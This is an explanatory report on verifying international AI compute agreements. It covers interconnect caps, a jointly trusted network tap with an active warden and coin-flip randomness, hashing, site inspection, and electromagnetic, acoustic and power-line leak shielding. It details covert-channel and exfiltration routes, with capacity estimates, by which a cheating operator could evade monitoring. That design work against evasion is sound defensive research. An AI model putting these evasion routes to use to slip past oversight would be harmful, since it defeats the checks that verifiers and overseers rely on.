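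A cap does little against reinforcement learning and other training that sends few updates. Scher and Thiergart concede that a cap may fail if most of the computation in training shifts to generating data. LoRA makes each update small by training only a small set of added weights. If these amounted to 0.1% of a 70-billion-weight model, an update would be 140 megabytes and would cross a 1-megabit-per-second link in 19 minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither reinforcement learning nor LoRA, and they list both among the questions to settle before anyone relies on interconnect limits.

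### Inference is outgrowing the cap

The cap also has to leave enough room for permitted work, and inference has become much faster since Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimate. At 10,000 tokens per second per chip, a pod of 128 chips would need about 22 megabits per second for the tokens alone. Even Sarbakysh and Moskvin's own estimate for a 72-chip rack, 1.4 megabytes per second, exceeds their cap. The labels that normally accompany each token would increase the traffic more than a hundredfold, so the prover would have to remove them inside the pod and restore them outside.

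Scher and Thiergart expect that compression could reduce a token to less than one bit, which would bring the traffic of the 128-chip pod close to 1 megabit per second. The parties could also raise the cap as chips improve. A higher cap wouldn't necessarily make cheating easier, because faster chips also shorten training steps, so a cheating prover would need a faster link. Images are harder to accommodate. In the four-chip trial, the image generator produced one image every two seconds, and its bursts were more than five times Scher and Thiergart's limit. They suggest restricting most pods to text and monitoring the others more closely.

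A further difficulty is that some services spread the work on a single request over many machines. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that inference with the largest models has historically required tightly connected clusters. DeepSeek's prompt-processing servers, for example, pass their intermediate results, called the key-value cache, to the servers that generate replies. For a model with Covenant-72B's dimensions, the cache is about 330 kilobytes per token, so the cache for a 2,000-token prompt would take almost an hour and a half to cross a 1-megabit-per-second link. The two sets of servers would therefore have to be in the same pod, and a company that now keeps them in separate pods would have to rebuild its network.

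### The American export threshold

The United States has already tried to control AI chips by their interconnect speed, though with a far higher threshold. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for exporting chips to China if they both exceeded a threshold for processing power and could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA's A100 had exactly that speed. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the H800, a version of the H100 with the rate reduced from 900 to 400.

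These chips were still very good for training. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the base model for R1. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the interconnect test and began judging chips by total processing power and processing power per unit of area, which brought the A800 and H800 under the licence requirement.

The 2022 threshold failed partly because it was just below the data rate of the best chips, so chipmakers could comply with a modest reduction. Scher and Thiergart's cap is about three million times lower than the H800's rate and applies to a whole pod, so a similar redesign would not get around it. Developers will still design their methods to fit whatever cap the parties choose. The Commerce Department rewrote its rule after a year, but changing this cap may take longer because rival states would have to agree on a new number while one of them might be benefiting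 from the current cap.

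## Building a network tap that neither side has to trust

Every prompt and reply has to cross the data-centre edge, so the parties can't cap traffic there as tightly as they can between pods. Instead, they need a record of what crosses. The most detailed design for recording equipment that both sides could accept is the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues published in April 2026 and later presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

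The device hashes the contents of every packet, so that the prover can't change them later, and rewrites the parts of a packet that could carry a hidden message. Both jobs need digital processors, so the device applies Cankaya's principle of having each party check the other's processors with its own.

### Splitters and one-way links

Optical splitters supply the data for these checks. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused side by side, so close that some of the light in one leaks into the other. Another kind is a small glass chip with light paths etched into it. Neither contains transistors or software, so there is no circuit to hide a switch in, and an inspector can examine the glass under a microscope. The loss of light that makes splitters awkward to use on existing data-centre links matters less here, because the designers can choose lasers and receivers that allow for it.

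A splitter works in both directions, however, so a device on the side branch could shine light back into the main fibre and disturb the data or send a message. The design therefore includes optical isolators, which let light through one way only. Telecommunications engineers use them to protect lasers from reflections. A typical isolator uses a magnet to turn the polarisation of the light, so that light coming back is polarised at the wrong angle to pass through a filter.

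An isolator works only at certain wavelengths, so Cankaya suggests further precautions in a later working paper. The transmitter would have no light detector, and the receiver would have no laser. The prover could also attach splitters on either side of the isolator to look for light going the wrong way. There should never be any, so even a faint signal would be a reason to investigate.

### From the edge to the warden

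A user's request reaches the site as an encrypted packet. It passes through the router at the edge of the network to a gateway, which decrypts it. The readable packet then goes through the Secure Gateway Device to a server. The reply takes the same route in reverse.

The prover owns the gateway and could use it to replace a user's request with a secret instruction without the verifier seeing. But the instruction still has to cross the device to reach the chips, so it ends up in the record, and the prover may later have to explain it. The verifier therefore doesn't need to trust the gateway, as long as it sits outside the monitored perimeter.

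Each packet consists of a payload, such as a piece of a prompt or reply, and a header with the information the network needs to deliver it. Hashing is enough for the payload, because the verifier can have it checked later by replay. Replay doesn't help with the header, because much of it is arbitrary. When a computer opens a connection, for example, it picks a port number to identify the connection and a 32-bit starting number for counting the data it sends. Almost any choice will work, so a program could be written to choose numbers that encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one freely chosen bit per connection, at 1,000 connections per second, adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The usual range of port numbers provides nearly 15 such bits per connection.

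The device removes these messages with an active warden, which rewrites the free fields of every packet. The name comes from a problem that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described in the 1980s, in which two prisoners plan an escape through messages that a warden can read. A warden who also changes the messages is called active. Researchers built a software version for internet traffic in the early 2000s, and a team at Rice University built a much faster one in 2020.

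The warden can set some fields to a fixed value, such as zero for the padding that brings short packets up to a minimum length. It fills other fields with random values because they have to remain unpredictable. Early internet software used starting numbers that attackers could guess, which let them insert data into other people's connections.

The computers at either end still use the numbers they chose, so the warden has to translate. Suppose a server picks the starting number 5,000 and the warden replaces it with 905,000. The warden then adds 900,000 to the count in every later packet from the server and subtracts 900,000 from every acknowledgement that comes back. It translates port numbers in a similar way. To do this, the warden keeps a table with about 200 bytes for each open connection.

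Either party could misuse a warden it built. The prover's warden might hide a message in a header, while the verifier's might slip stolen data into packets bound for the internet. Splitters therefore send a copy of the warden's output to both parties' checking devices. Each device already has the random value that should come next, and will detect if the warden writes anything else.

Comparing the bits can miss hidden signals, because a laser can also vary the colour or polarisation of its light in ways that an ordinary receiver ignores. It would probably be safer for the verifier to supply the warden. Outgoing packets go straight from the warden to the prover's gateway, which reads the bits and sends them on with its own laser. This would remove anything the verifier had hidden in the light, just as the warden would already have removed anything the prover's servers had hidden there.

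### Random values that neither side chose

If one party supplied the warden's random values, it could choose them to encode a message, so the parties generate the values together using a coin-flip protocol. Each party's number-generating device picks a number and sends the other device a commitment to it. The devices reveal their numbers only after both commitments have arrived. They then combine the numbers bit by bit using XOR, which gives 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ.

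Here is how the devices might produce a four-bit value:

| Step | Prover's device | Verifier's device |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a number | 1011 | 0110 |
| Send a commitment | Hash of 1011 plus a long random string | Hash of 0110 plus another long random string |
| Reveal | 1011 and its string | 0110 and its string |
| Check the other side | Hashes 0110 with the verifier's string | Hashes 1011 with the prover's string |
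| Combine | 1011 XOR 0110 = 1101 | 1011 XOR 0110 = 1101 |

The warden writes 1101 into the header. To get 0000, the prover would have had to pick 0110, the verifier's number, which it didn't know when it committed to its own. If the verifier's number is truly random, all 16 results are equally likely whatever the prover picks. The same is true in reverse, so each party needs to trust only its own number generator.

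The long random strings are essential because there are only 16 four-bit numbers. Without the strings, the prover could hash all 16, see which hash matched the verifier's commitment, and then pick the number that gave the result it wanted. Each device must also reject a commitment identical to its own. Otherwise the prover could force a result of 0000 by sending back a copy of the verifier's commitment, waiting for the verifier to reveal its number and string, and then revealing the same ones.

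The protocol's last step has a well-known weakness. The device that reveals second can work out the result before the other does, and can fake a breakdown if the result doesn't suit its owner. A party that did this often enough could select the results it liked. Cankaya and colleagues have the devices prepare values in bulk, and the warden uses them in strict order. If the devices commit to a whole list at once, a device that doesn't reveal its values discards the entire list, which would be hard to do repeatedly without attracting attention. The parties would still have to agree on how many breakdowns to tolerate.

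Preparing the values in advance also means that no packet waits for a coin flip. But the verifier's device then knows the starting numbers of connections the prover hasn't opened yet, and an attacker could use these numbers to interfere with those connections. The parties therefore have to prevent the device from sending anything to the outside.

### Release on a fixed schedule

A sender can also encode information in when each packet leaves. Cankaya cites a maximum of 81,913 bits per second for a 1-gigabit link carrying full-sized packets, which is one bit per packet. The warden removes most of this information by holding packets in a buffer, for example for 10 milliseconds, and then releasing them on a fixed schedule at the link's full speed. For a 10-millisecond delay on a 100-gigabit link, the buffer has to hold about 125 megabytes. Few users would notice that delay.

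Whoever supplies the warden could make it deviate slightly from the schedule. The other party can detect this by timing the copy that arrives through its splitter, but only if the deviation is large enough for its clock and receiver to measure.

### Hashing the contents

The hash processor belongs to the verifier, and a splitter supplies it with the traffic from the main fibre. It hashes only the payloads, so it doesn't matter whether the warden rewrites the headers before or after this step. Cankaya would like the processor's circuits to be fixed and as simple as possible. They would read the headers to find where each payload begins, but would never interpret the payload. The prover then can't take control of the processor by sending it a carefully constructed file, as attackers often do with ordinary software.

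The verifier could program the processor to send something other than hashes. To prevent this, the prover recomputes every hash from its own copy of the traffic and compares the results. Both parties must therefore be able to compute the hash function, and Cankaya and colleagues suggest SHA-3, a public standard that needs no secret key.

Even a correct hash can reveal a secret if it covers too little unpredictable text. Some services send each token of a reply in a separate packet, wrapped in a standard template. If the verifier can predict the template, a packet has only about 200,000 possible contents, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. The verifier could hash all of them in advance and recover the reply by matching the hashes it receives. Details such as the time or a request number make the template harder to predict, but a time in whole seconds adds little protection because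 the verifier knows roughly when the hash arrived.

Hashing several tokens together makes them much harder to guess. Cankaya and colleagues consider an attacker with one chip that computes 200 trillion hashes per second, the speed of Bitcoin-mining hardware. They assume about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point in a text. The chip could try every plausible sequence of six tokens within a month, but not every sequence of seven. They recommend at least 10 tokens per packet, or hashing packets in larger groups, such as 100 at a time.

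Ten tokens may be too few. A good language model can often narrow the next token down to far fewer than 1,000 candidates, and if only ten were plausible at each point, the same chip could cover 20 tokens. Groups of 100 packets are safer and produce fewer hashes. A site with 100,000 chips would generate about 200 petabytes of hashes a year if it hashed every token separately, and about 2 petabytes with groups of 100. However, larger groups require the prover to reproduce more traffic whenever the verifier asks to check a hash.

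### Sending the hashes to the verifier

The hashes leave the device on a separate fibre, where a splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. Each party records when the hashes reach it. The hash processor does not add timestamps, because the last digits of a precise time could carry hidden information.

The verifier's processor could still hide stolen data in the timing of correct hashes or in the light that carries them. The prover therefore installs its own re-timing stage on the fibre. This stage converts the light into electrical signals, which destroys anything hidden in the light's colour or polarisation, and then sends the hashes on with a new laser. Cankaya suggests releasing them in batches or at random intervals to remove the original timing too.

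That puts a prover's device on the verifier's line, where it could alter or drop hashes. Another splitter after the re-timing stage sends a copy back to the hash processor, which compares the hashes that went through with the ones it sent.

It is not clear how the hash processor would report a mismatch, because its only connection to the verifier runs through the prover's equipment. The verifier's device for checking the warden has the same problem. Both devices handle readable customer data, so the prover will not allow either a private line out of the building. Cankaya lists a secure alarm among the open problems.

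Cankaya suggests a possible partial solution, in which the tap would regularly sign a short fingerprint of all the hashes so far, so that the verifier would notice if any had gone missing or changed. But a signature is another string that the prover can't calculate for itself, and many signature schemes include a random number, which could conceal stolen data. The parties would need a scheme with only one valid signature for each message.

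The prover also has to decide whether to check each hash before or after sending it on. If the re-timing stage forwards hashes immediately, a false one could carry 32 bytes of stolen data to the verifier before the prover notices. The safer option is to hold each hash until the prover has calculated its own, and block any that differ. The verifier would then learn only that a hash had failed. A dishonest processor could still cause failures on purpose and leak one bit each time, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree on how many faults to allow before they investigate. The limit also protects the verifier, because every blocked hash leaves a gap in the record that the prover might exploit.

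### What can still get out

The device restricts only what leaves the site. Users can type anything they like, and rewriting their prompts to remove hidden messages might make the service worse, so Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem for later. A prover could therefore send in secret instructions and have the chips carry them out. The device is meant to stop the prover from getting a useful amount of data back.

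Even with a fixed schedule, the prover can signal through timing by varying how many packets it sends in each window. On a 100-gigabit link, a 10-millisecond window fits up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes, so the packet count can carry about 19 bits per window, or 1,900 bits per second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take more than a century to leave the site.

The order of the packets is a much bigger problem. Research on hidden messages is usually about a single connection, but the prover controls every connection leaving its site and can encode a message in the choice of which one sends next. Cankaya and colleagues describe the capacity as potentially very high but give no figure. With 1,000 open connections, each choice could convey about 10 bits, so the upper limit on a full link is around 600 megabits per second. At that rate, the same one-terabyte model would take less than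 four hours to send. In Cankaya's earlier description of the device, the warden released packets in their original order, which would have left this route open.

In the current design, the warden instead sends a fixed number of packets for each connection in every window and chooses the order of the connections itself. The prover can then signal only by opening and closing connections. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to carry far less information, though they do not estimate how much. The design will also use up some capacity, since idle connections would presumably have to send filler.

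Faked hardware failures are another possibility. A site with 200,000 chips can expect about 96 failures a day, and the point at which a failure cuts off a reply could carry up to 13 bits.

| Where information could hide | Upper estimate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets per window | 1,900 bits per second on a 100-gigabit link | Fixed number for each connection |
| Order of packets | About 600 megabits per second on the same link, with 1,000 connections | Order set by the warden |
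| Replies cut short by faked failures | About 1,000 bits per day for 200,000 chips | Check the failure rate; add artificial failures |

With these remedies in place, the largest remaining route is the wording of the model's replies, which the warden doesn't alter and the verifier has to check by replay. Payloads can also contain details that nobody can verify afterwards, such as a chip's temperature or fan speed. The parties would need rules on how much of this data a site may send out.

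No remedy eliminates the leakage, and Cankaya and colleagues think it is probably futile to try. Most useful results of AI work are far too large to leave through the remaining routes, but a secret job with a very short answer might need to send only a few bits. Stopping such a job requires evidence of what the chips are computing, which a tap at the edge can't supply by itself.

### What engineers have built

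Cankaya and colleagues have tested the design only in a Python simulation, which processed about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. Python is a slow language, so this speed is a poor guide to what dedicated hardware could do. A simulation also leaves out the physical threats that matter most to the parties, such as a rigged laser or a tampered splitter.

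Some of the individual parts have better evidence. NetWarden, the active warden from Rice University, handled 100-gigabit links and could track 200,000 connections at once. That is probably enough connections for the edge of a data centre, where Cankaya and colleagues expect only thousands at a time. A site with 100,000 chips would need several such devices for its user traffic. Google already spreads comparable work over many machines, and one of its ordinary servers can process 37 gigabits per second of internet traffic in software.

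But NetWarden is a reprogrammed commercial switch, and its designers assumed that its owner could trust it. Cankaya expects a treaty to require hardware better protected against supply-chain tampering, such as an FPGA built for the purpose. Nobody has yet made an active warden entirely from FPGA circuits.

Taps that record traffic are already common in industries where some users have reasons to hide what they do. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 devices from the network company Arista to copy, timestamp and store the traffic on its trading network. European financial rules require accurate timestamps so that regulators can reconstruct what happened. Some traders try to mislead the market. In 2013 an American regulator ordered the trader Michael Coscia and his firm to pay $2.8 million for spoofing, or placing orders while intending to cancel them. Telecommunications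 companies also use taps for legal wiretaps, and one supplier has installed its equipment at about 100 American providers.

These examples show that commercial taps can record fast links reliably enough for the results to serve as legal evidence, but not that two rivals can share one. A stock exchange chooses its own equipment and has no reason to fear that the equipment is spying for the traders. The connections that let each party check the other's processors are the new part of the Secure Gateway Device and also the least tested.

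Nobody appears to have demonstrated the complete device in hardware. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reported in August that a small group of engineers was working on similar technology. Amodo Design's pilot combines taps with replay, but a working tap is only one part of the design. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, wrote on 1 December that the technical tools for verification "aren't ready to deploy today". David is not an expert, but Cankaya's list of unfinished work supports this assessment. It includes the alarm, how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and how many packets each hash should cover.

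A first demonstration need not be expensive. Cankaya and colleagues think it would need only one AI server, one gateway device built from FPGAs and one server to check the results, and that a small team could build the device in a few months. They also want security specialists to attack the device. A fair test would need two teams of attackers, one trying to smuggle a result past the warden and the other trying to steal the prover's data through the hashes.

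## Inspecting cables, devices and enclosures together

The Secure Gateway Device can record only the traffic that passes through it. A radio hidden in a server would bypass it, and so would a fibre that an installer had plugged into the wrong socket. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone is physically monitoring the site, but they do not specify how.

Most treaty proposals therefore call for inspection in person. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections (which one party can demand at short notice if it suspects a violation) and five include tamper-proof cameras. Ansari considers site inspection ready to use now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

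The work inside the building is less settled. Baker adapted a detailed procedure from nuclear arms control for counting chips and detecting tampering, but it doesn't cover installing network taps. Combining it with other proposals gives a rough sequence of steps, from the first drawing to a surprise visit.

### Agreeing on a reference design

Inspectors can recognise a wrong part only if they know what the right one looks like. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same design for the monitoring equipment, keep it as simple as possible, publish it and perhaps develop it together. The prover could hand over parts lists and drawings for the AI servers, and the parties could set aside one server of each type as a reference unit.

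The reference unit is a weak point, because if it contains a hidden device, servers with the same device will match it. It would be safer to draw the unit at random from an ordinary shipment and take apart a second one from the same shipment. Experts would still have to account for every component, since a manufacturer could have put the same unwanted part in every server. Comparing servers also doesn't detect backdoors inside the chips.

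### Drawing devices at random

Neither party should choose alone which servers to inspect, because the prover would avoid the altered ones and the verifier could pick those most likely to hold valuable secrets. The coin-flip protocol that supplies the warden's random values would also work here. With 1,024 servers numbered from 0, each party would pick a number from 0 to 1,023. They would add the two numbers and subtract 1,024 if the total is 1,024 or more. If the prover picked 700 and the verifier 519, the total of 1,219 would select server 195.

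The draw should take place after the inspectors arrive, because a prover that knew the result a day earlier could clean up the chosen servers. Baker also wants inspectors to watch the exits, so that nobody can move equipment into a room they have already searched. Storage sites would have to keep each chip for a minimum period. Otherwise, the operator could always say that the chosen chip had just left.

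The prover needs a random draw too, because it has to let the verifier's equipment into its building. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover scan all of this equipment and take a random sample apart. The verifier could deliver more taps than the site needs, and each tap could be assigned at random to the laboratory or the racks. The verifier would then risk exposure if it had tampered with more than a few taps.

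### From the factory to the rack

A clean device can still be altered on the way to the site, so the parties need a chain of custody, a record of who held the device at every stage. Baker and colleagues would let the prover oversee the manufacture and assembly of the monitoring equipment. Baker's procedure for AI chips adds cameras throughout transport, satellite tracking of the vehicles, and checks of random serial numbers at storage sites and data centres.

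Servers that were already running when the agreement began have no such record, so inspectors would have to examine more of them or examine them more thoroughly. This matters because the approach is supposed to work with existing hardware.

A serial number is easy to copy, and someone with physical access may be able to extract a secret key from a chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) instead identifies each chip by a fingerprint of the hardware itself, and correctly recognised up to 100% of the chips in small tests. Such a fingerprint could show that the right chip had arrived, but not whether someone had added something next to it.

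*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests another check, in which an exporter asks a buyer at short notice to return randomly chosen chips. The paper rates this check as new and relatively invasive. Its purpose is to confirm where exported chips are, but it would also let the exporter examine the returned chips in a laboratory.

### Installation, seals and cameras

Technicians from both parties should be present when the taps are installed. They would compare every cable with the link inventory, send test signals to confirm where each fibre leads, and film the work. Powering the taps is harder to arrange. If the prover supplies the electricity, it can switch a tap off, but if the verifier brings its own power supply, the prover has another foreign device to examine.

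The technicians would then seal the equipment. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency already does this with nuclear materials, using seals that each carry a unique identifier and that inspectors examine on later visits. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), Cankaya's survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes setting the verifier's electronics in clear resin filled with reflective particles. The inspectors would record the pattern of the particles, which would be very hard to recreate after breaking the resin. The resin would reveal tampering after manufacture but not during it.

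Cankaya never relies on seals alone, and Vavrek and colleagues assumed that a state could defeat most seals unnoticed. Cameras make tampering harder because the prover would have to fool them as well as the seal. But a camera in a data centre also records staff, screens and equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest cameras that reveal tampering and that inspectors check on site, so the footage doesn't have to leave the building.

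### Coming back unannounced

Under its older agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency had to give 24 hours' notice of a nuclear inspection. States that accepted its stronger rules agreed to 2 hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The New START treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year.

With two hours' notice, the prover may have time to pull a small device out of a server, but would have to do it in front of the cameras. Short notice and continuous filming therefore work much better together than alone. The host's representatives would accompany the inspectors throughout, as they do in nuclear inspections.

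Some sites may be too sensitive for this kind of inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow foreign inspectors less physical access there and rely more on automated monitoring. If the available checks did not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the hardware off, and inspectors would confirm that it stayed off.

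Inspecting cables, devices and enclosures together would be demanding. Ansari cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Its designers called that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

### What to watch, what to sample and what never to trust

Nobody can examine everything all the time, so Cankaya divides the work as follows:

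| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | People entering and leaving, and the devices they touch; the outer perimeter; the cables of taps and sensors; radio signals and sound from the servers |
| Random inspection | Splitters, isolators and other parts without digital logic; the sensors themselves; who made each device; seals |
| No trust, even after inspection | Chips that the party relying on them did not make at home; software that it neither wrote nor can prove correct |

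The last row follows from the nuclear laboratories' failure to find a way to clear a complex chip. Inspectors can confirm that a tap's processor came from the expected supplier, but the other party still has to check the processor's output.

If checking a splitter or isolator requires cutting it open, Cankaya wants it to be replaceable while the system is running, so that inspectors can take it to a laboratory at short notice.

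### Four depths of inspection

The deeper inspectors look, the more they can find, but the more they disrupt the prover's work and learn about its technology.

| Inspection | What it can find | Downtime | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual check and simple measurements | Unlisted cables, broken seals, leaking enclosures | Little or none | Site layout, equipment models |
| Opening a server | Undeclared disks, radios and circuit boards | Server offline during the check | Internal layout; data on disks |
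| X-ray comparison with a reference unit | Parts whose insides differ from the reference | Longer, especially if parts must come out | Construction of components |
| Destructive teardown | Devices buried inside ordinary-looking parts | Permanent loss of the hardware | Potentially the full design and any stored data |

MIRI's survey suggests that superficial checks could cover most of a site's pods. For instance, an inspector can test a metal enclosure by switching on a transmitter inside and measuring how much of the signal gets out.

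Opening a server would reveal a disk the prover had not declared. This matters if the agreement requires regular memory wipes, in which the verifier has the machines overwrite everything they hold with random data. A secret disk would let the prover keep a banned model through the wipe.

X-ray comparison is an established way to detect counterfeit electronic parts. Teardown is more thorough, and a verifier that can take the hardware away has practically unlimited time to search it. The prover would want to remove the disks first, but disks are also possible hiding places, so the parties might have to take them apart on site. A verifier working alone could plant a device and claim to have found it, which is a good reason for both parties to attend the teardown.

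Cankaya isn't sure that even a teardown would give inspectors the advantage over a state that has hidden a device deep in ordinary-looking hardware. The survey offers only an intuition that intelligence agencies would know what to look for and that a cheater could not be certain what they would miss. That uncertainty may be enough to deter a covert adversary, but it isn't evidence that inspectors would find the device.

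### How many servers to open

The sampling formula for traffic records also works for servers. Take a site with 32 pods of 32 servers each, or 1,024 servers, where inspectors open 100 chosen at random. If a fraction *p* of the servers contain a forbidden device and an inspection recognises such a device with probability *d*, then the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p × d)^100

| Altered servers | Every device recognised | Half recognised | One in ten recognised |
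|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (one per pod) | 96% | 79% | 27% |
| 8 | 54% | 32% | 8% |
| 1 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

(The formula slightly understates the chances, because inspectors would not open the same server twice.)

The top row shows an advantage of drawing the monitored perimeter around each pod. A prover that needs a secret connection to every pod has to alter at least 32 servers, and a good inspection will probably find at least one of them. If the prover needs only one connection for the whole site, inspectors who open 100 servers will usually miss it.

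Repeated visits help if the inspectors missed a device by bad luck. With eight altered servers and a 50% chance of recognising each device, four visits, each checking a new random sample of servers, would raise the chance of discovery from 32% for a single visit to 79%. But if the device is inside a component that nobody takes apart, the chance of recognising it, *d*, is zero, and opening all 1,024 servers every week would not find it. Combining many superficial checks with a few very thorough ones is probably better than giving every server the same moderate inspection.

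### Signals that bypass the cables

A device that inspectors miss is useful to the prover only if it can communicate, so the perimeter has to block unapproved signals as well as unapproved cables. The main concerns in the survey are radio waves, sound, electrical signals on power lines, and light in hidden optical fibres. Sound can travel through air, metal and cooling water, and pipes can carry electrical signals.

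Some of these paths are fast. The survey cites laboratory demonstrations at speeds from about 1 kilobit to 17 megabits per second, although the fastest crossed only a few centimetres of steel. At 17 megabits per second, a 70-gigabyte model would take about nine hours to move.

Defenders can't anticipate every transmitter, but the Shannon–Hartley theorem, a basic result of information theory, limits them all. For a signal in steady random noise,

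C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where *C* is the maximum rate in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, *S* is the power of the signal at the receiver and *N* is the power of the noise. No method of encoding can reliably exceed this rate. Shielding reduces *S*, and a transmitter that broadcasts random noise raises *N*.

The table applies the formula to a band 1 gigahertz wide and a model with 70 billion weights at one byte each.

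| Signal compared with noise | Maximum rate | Time to move 70 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (0 decibels) | 1 gigabit per second | 9 minutes |
| 100 times weaker (−20) | 14 megabits | 11 hours |
| 10,000 times weaker (−40) | 144 kilobits | 45 days |
| About 290,000 times weaker (−55) | 5 kilobits | 3.5 years |
| 1,000,000 times weaker (−60) | 1.4 kilobits | 12 years |

Some existing enclosures, built to a US National Security Agency specification, weaken radio signals by 100 decibels between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz. That would be more than enough, but AI racks need openings for air, water, power and fibre, which make this hard to achieve. The survey instead proposes a cheap sheet-metal enclosure around each pod of eight racks. Air and cables would enter through ducts with at least two right-angled bends, and noise transmitters inside would mask any signals that still leaked out.

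The verifier would also place a radio sensor in the enclosure. Since the verifier knows what noise its own transmitter is producing, it can subtract that noise and listen for other signals. Ordinary radio equipment has reduced known noise by 39 decibels this way. The prover can't do the same because it doesn't know the noise in advance. To avoid detection, it would have to keep its signal extremely weak, which lowers the maximum rate further.

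The noise transmitter would worry the prover, however, because the noise could be encrypted data. Generating the noise jointly would reassure the prover, but the prover would then know exactly what noise to subtract. The prover would therefore have to rely on the enclosure to keep the noise in, and would want to test the enclosure.

Power lines need separate treatment because a filter has to let the electricity through, and commercial filters typically also pass frequencies in the kilohertz range. By the survey's count, each pod has 64 power cables. If each cable had a usable band of 10 kilohertz and the signal were as strong as the noise, together they could carry 640 kilobits per second, enough to move the 70-gigabyte model in ten days. According to the survey, added noise and sensors should reduce the rate to tens of bits per second per cable.

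Other defences are simpler. Air gaps and soft mountings stop vibration from passing between racks. Letting cooling water fall through air into a transparent tank interrupts sound and electrical signals. For fibre, the verifier can convert all outgoing light to electrical signals and back at the enclosure wall, or inspectors can search for optical parts that aren't in the agreed design.

### How much leakage to accept

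The survey aims to keep leaks to a few kilobits per second, since stopping them completely would cost far more. At 5 kilobits per second, the calculation for the 70-gigabyte model is

560,000,000,000 bits ÷ 5,000 bits per second = 112,000,000 seconds, or about 3.5 years

Such a slow link would be useless for conventional training across pods but less restrictive for text. At 17 bits per token, 5 kilobits per second carries about 290 tokens per second, or 25 million a day. That is a tiny share of what a pod can produce, but it could still be valuable to a government that needs answers to a few important questions. The survey calls such rates "borderline useless" for secretly spreading inference over several machines, especially if the verifier also wipes memory regularly.

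The limit also has to apply to the site as a whole. A site with 200,000 chips would have about 350 of these eight-rack pods. If each pod leaked a different part of the model at 5 kilobits per second and the prover could collect all the signals, the total would be about 1.7 megabits per second, enough to extract the model in less than four days. The walls of the building therefore need their own sensors and guards, even if every pod has an enclosure.

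### What the defences would cost

The survey estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the monitored cluster. For a pod of eight racks, it estimates $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5% of the racks' $32 million price. Most of the uncertainty comes from the power filters, which manufacturers now build largely by hand and to order. The low figure assumes mass production.

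These numbers came from three weeks of research, and Cankaya expects governments to build and attack a prototype before trusting the design. They also exclude guards and teardowns. Destroying ten racks at $4 million each would cost $40 million, as much as equipping about 270 pods at the upper price. At a site of 350 pods, four such teardowns a year would cost about 1.4% of the price of the racks, which is already more than the 1% target for the parts. Inspectors could save money by destroying only cheaper components in which something could easily be hidden.

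If time were short, Cankaya would begin by defending against the fast leaks that require no hidden hardware, mainly radio emissions from ordinary components and signals on power lines. The parties could add the other defences as factories increased filter production.

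## Checking recorded traffic without revealing it

If the cables and enclosures pass inspection, the verifier can assume that nearly everything leaving the site goes through a tap. But the verifier receives only hashes of this traffic, and the prover won't let it read the data itself. Cankaya proposes checking the data in an evaluation environment, an isolated set of computers inside the prover's data centre. The data never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

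### One challenge from start to finish

The tap hashes a pod's packets in groups without identifying their contents, so one group may hold the end of a reply to a customer and the start of a file. The prover therefore keeps a manifest, a list that matches ranges of hashes to particular replies and files, in case the verifier picks that traffic for checking months later. The prover can give the verifier a version with general labels, such as "reply to a prompt" or "file download", so that the verifier can choose one type of traffic to check. False labels do little harm, because the evaluation environment checks them.

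The challenge then goes through six steps:

1. The verifier sends its choice of hashes into the environment over a one-way optical link, which the prover monitors with splitters.
2. The prover supplies the packets behind those hashes, the matching part of the manifest, and the technical details needed to repeat the computation.
3. Each party's computer hashes the packets again, compares the results with the stored hashes, and reassembles the prompt and the reply.
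4. Each computer replays the declared work and compares the output with the recorded reply.
5. Software screens the prompt and reply for violations, such as an unapproved model or a forbidden use.
6. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves through splitters and a re-timing stage, as the tap's hashes do.

If nothing is wrong, the outgoing message might contain only the challenged hashes. Otherwise, it could identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

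If the prover can't produce the packets, or they don't match the hashes, the challenge ends early and the prover fails, because it was responsible for keeping the data. A replay that gives a different reply is harder to interpret. The prover may have lied about the model, but it may also have recorded the wrong software version, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers disagree with each other, no verdict leaves the environment, and the fault may lie in one of the computers instead of the prover's records. The prover's computer could disagree on purpose to block an incriminating verdict, so a disagreement must also trigger an investigation. The parties have to negotiate what an investigation involves. The verifier's computer could also leak data through deliberate disagreements, so the parties must agree on a limit on faults in the environment, as they do for the tap.

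### The computers inside the environment

Cankaya recommends at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They should have different hardware and software, so that one flaw doesn't affect them all. Splitters give each cluster the same inputs.

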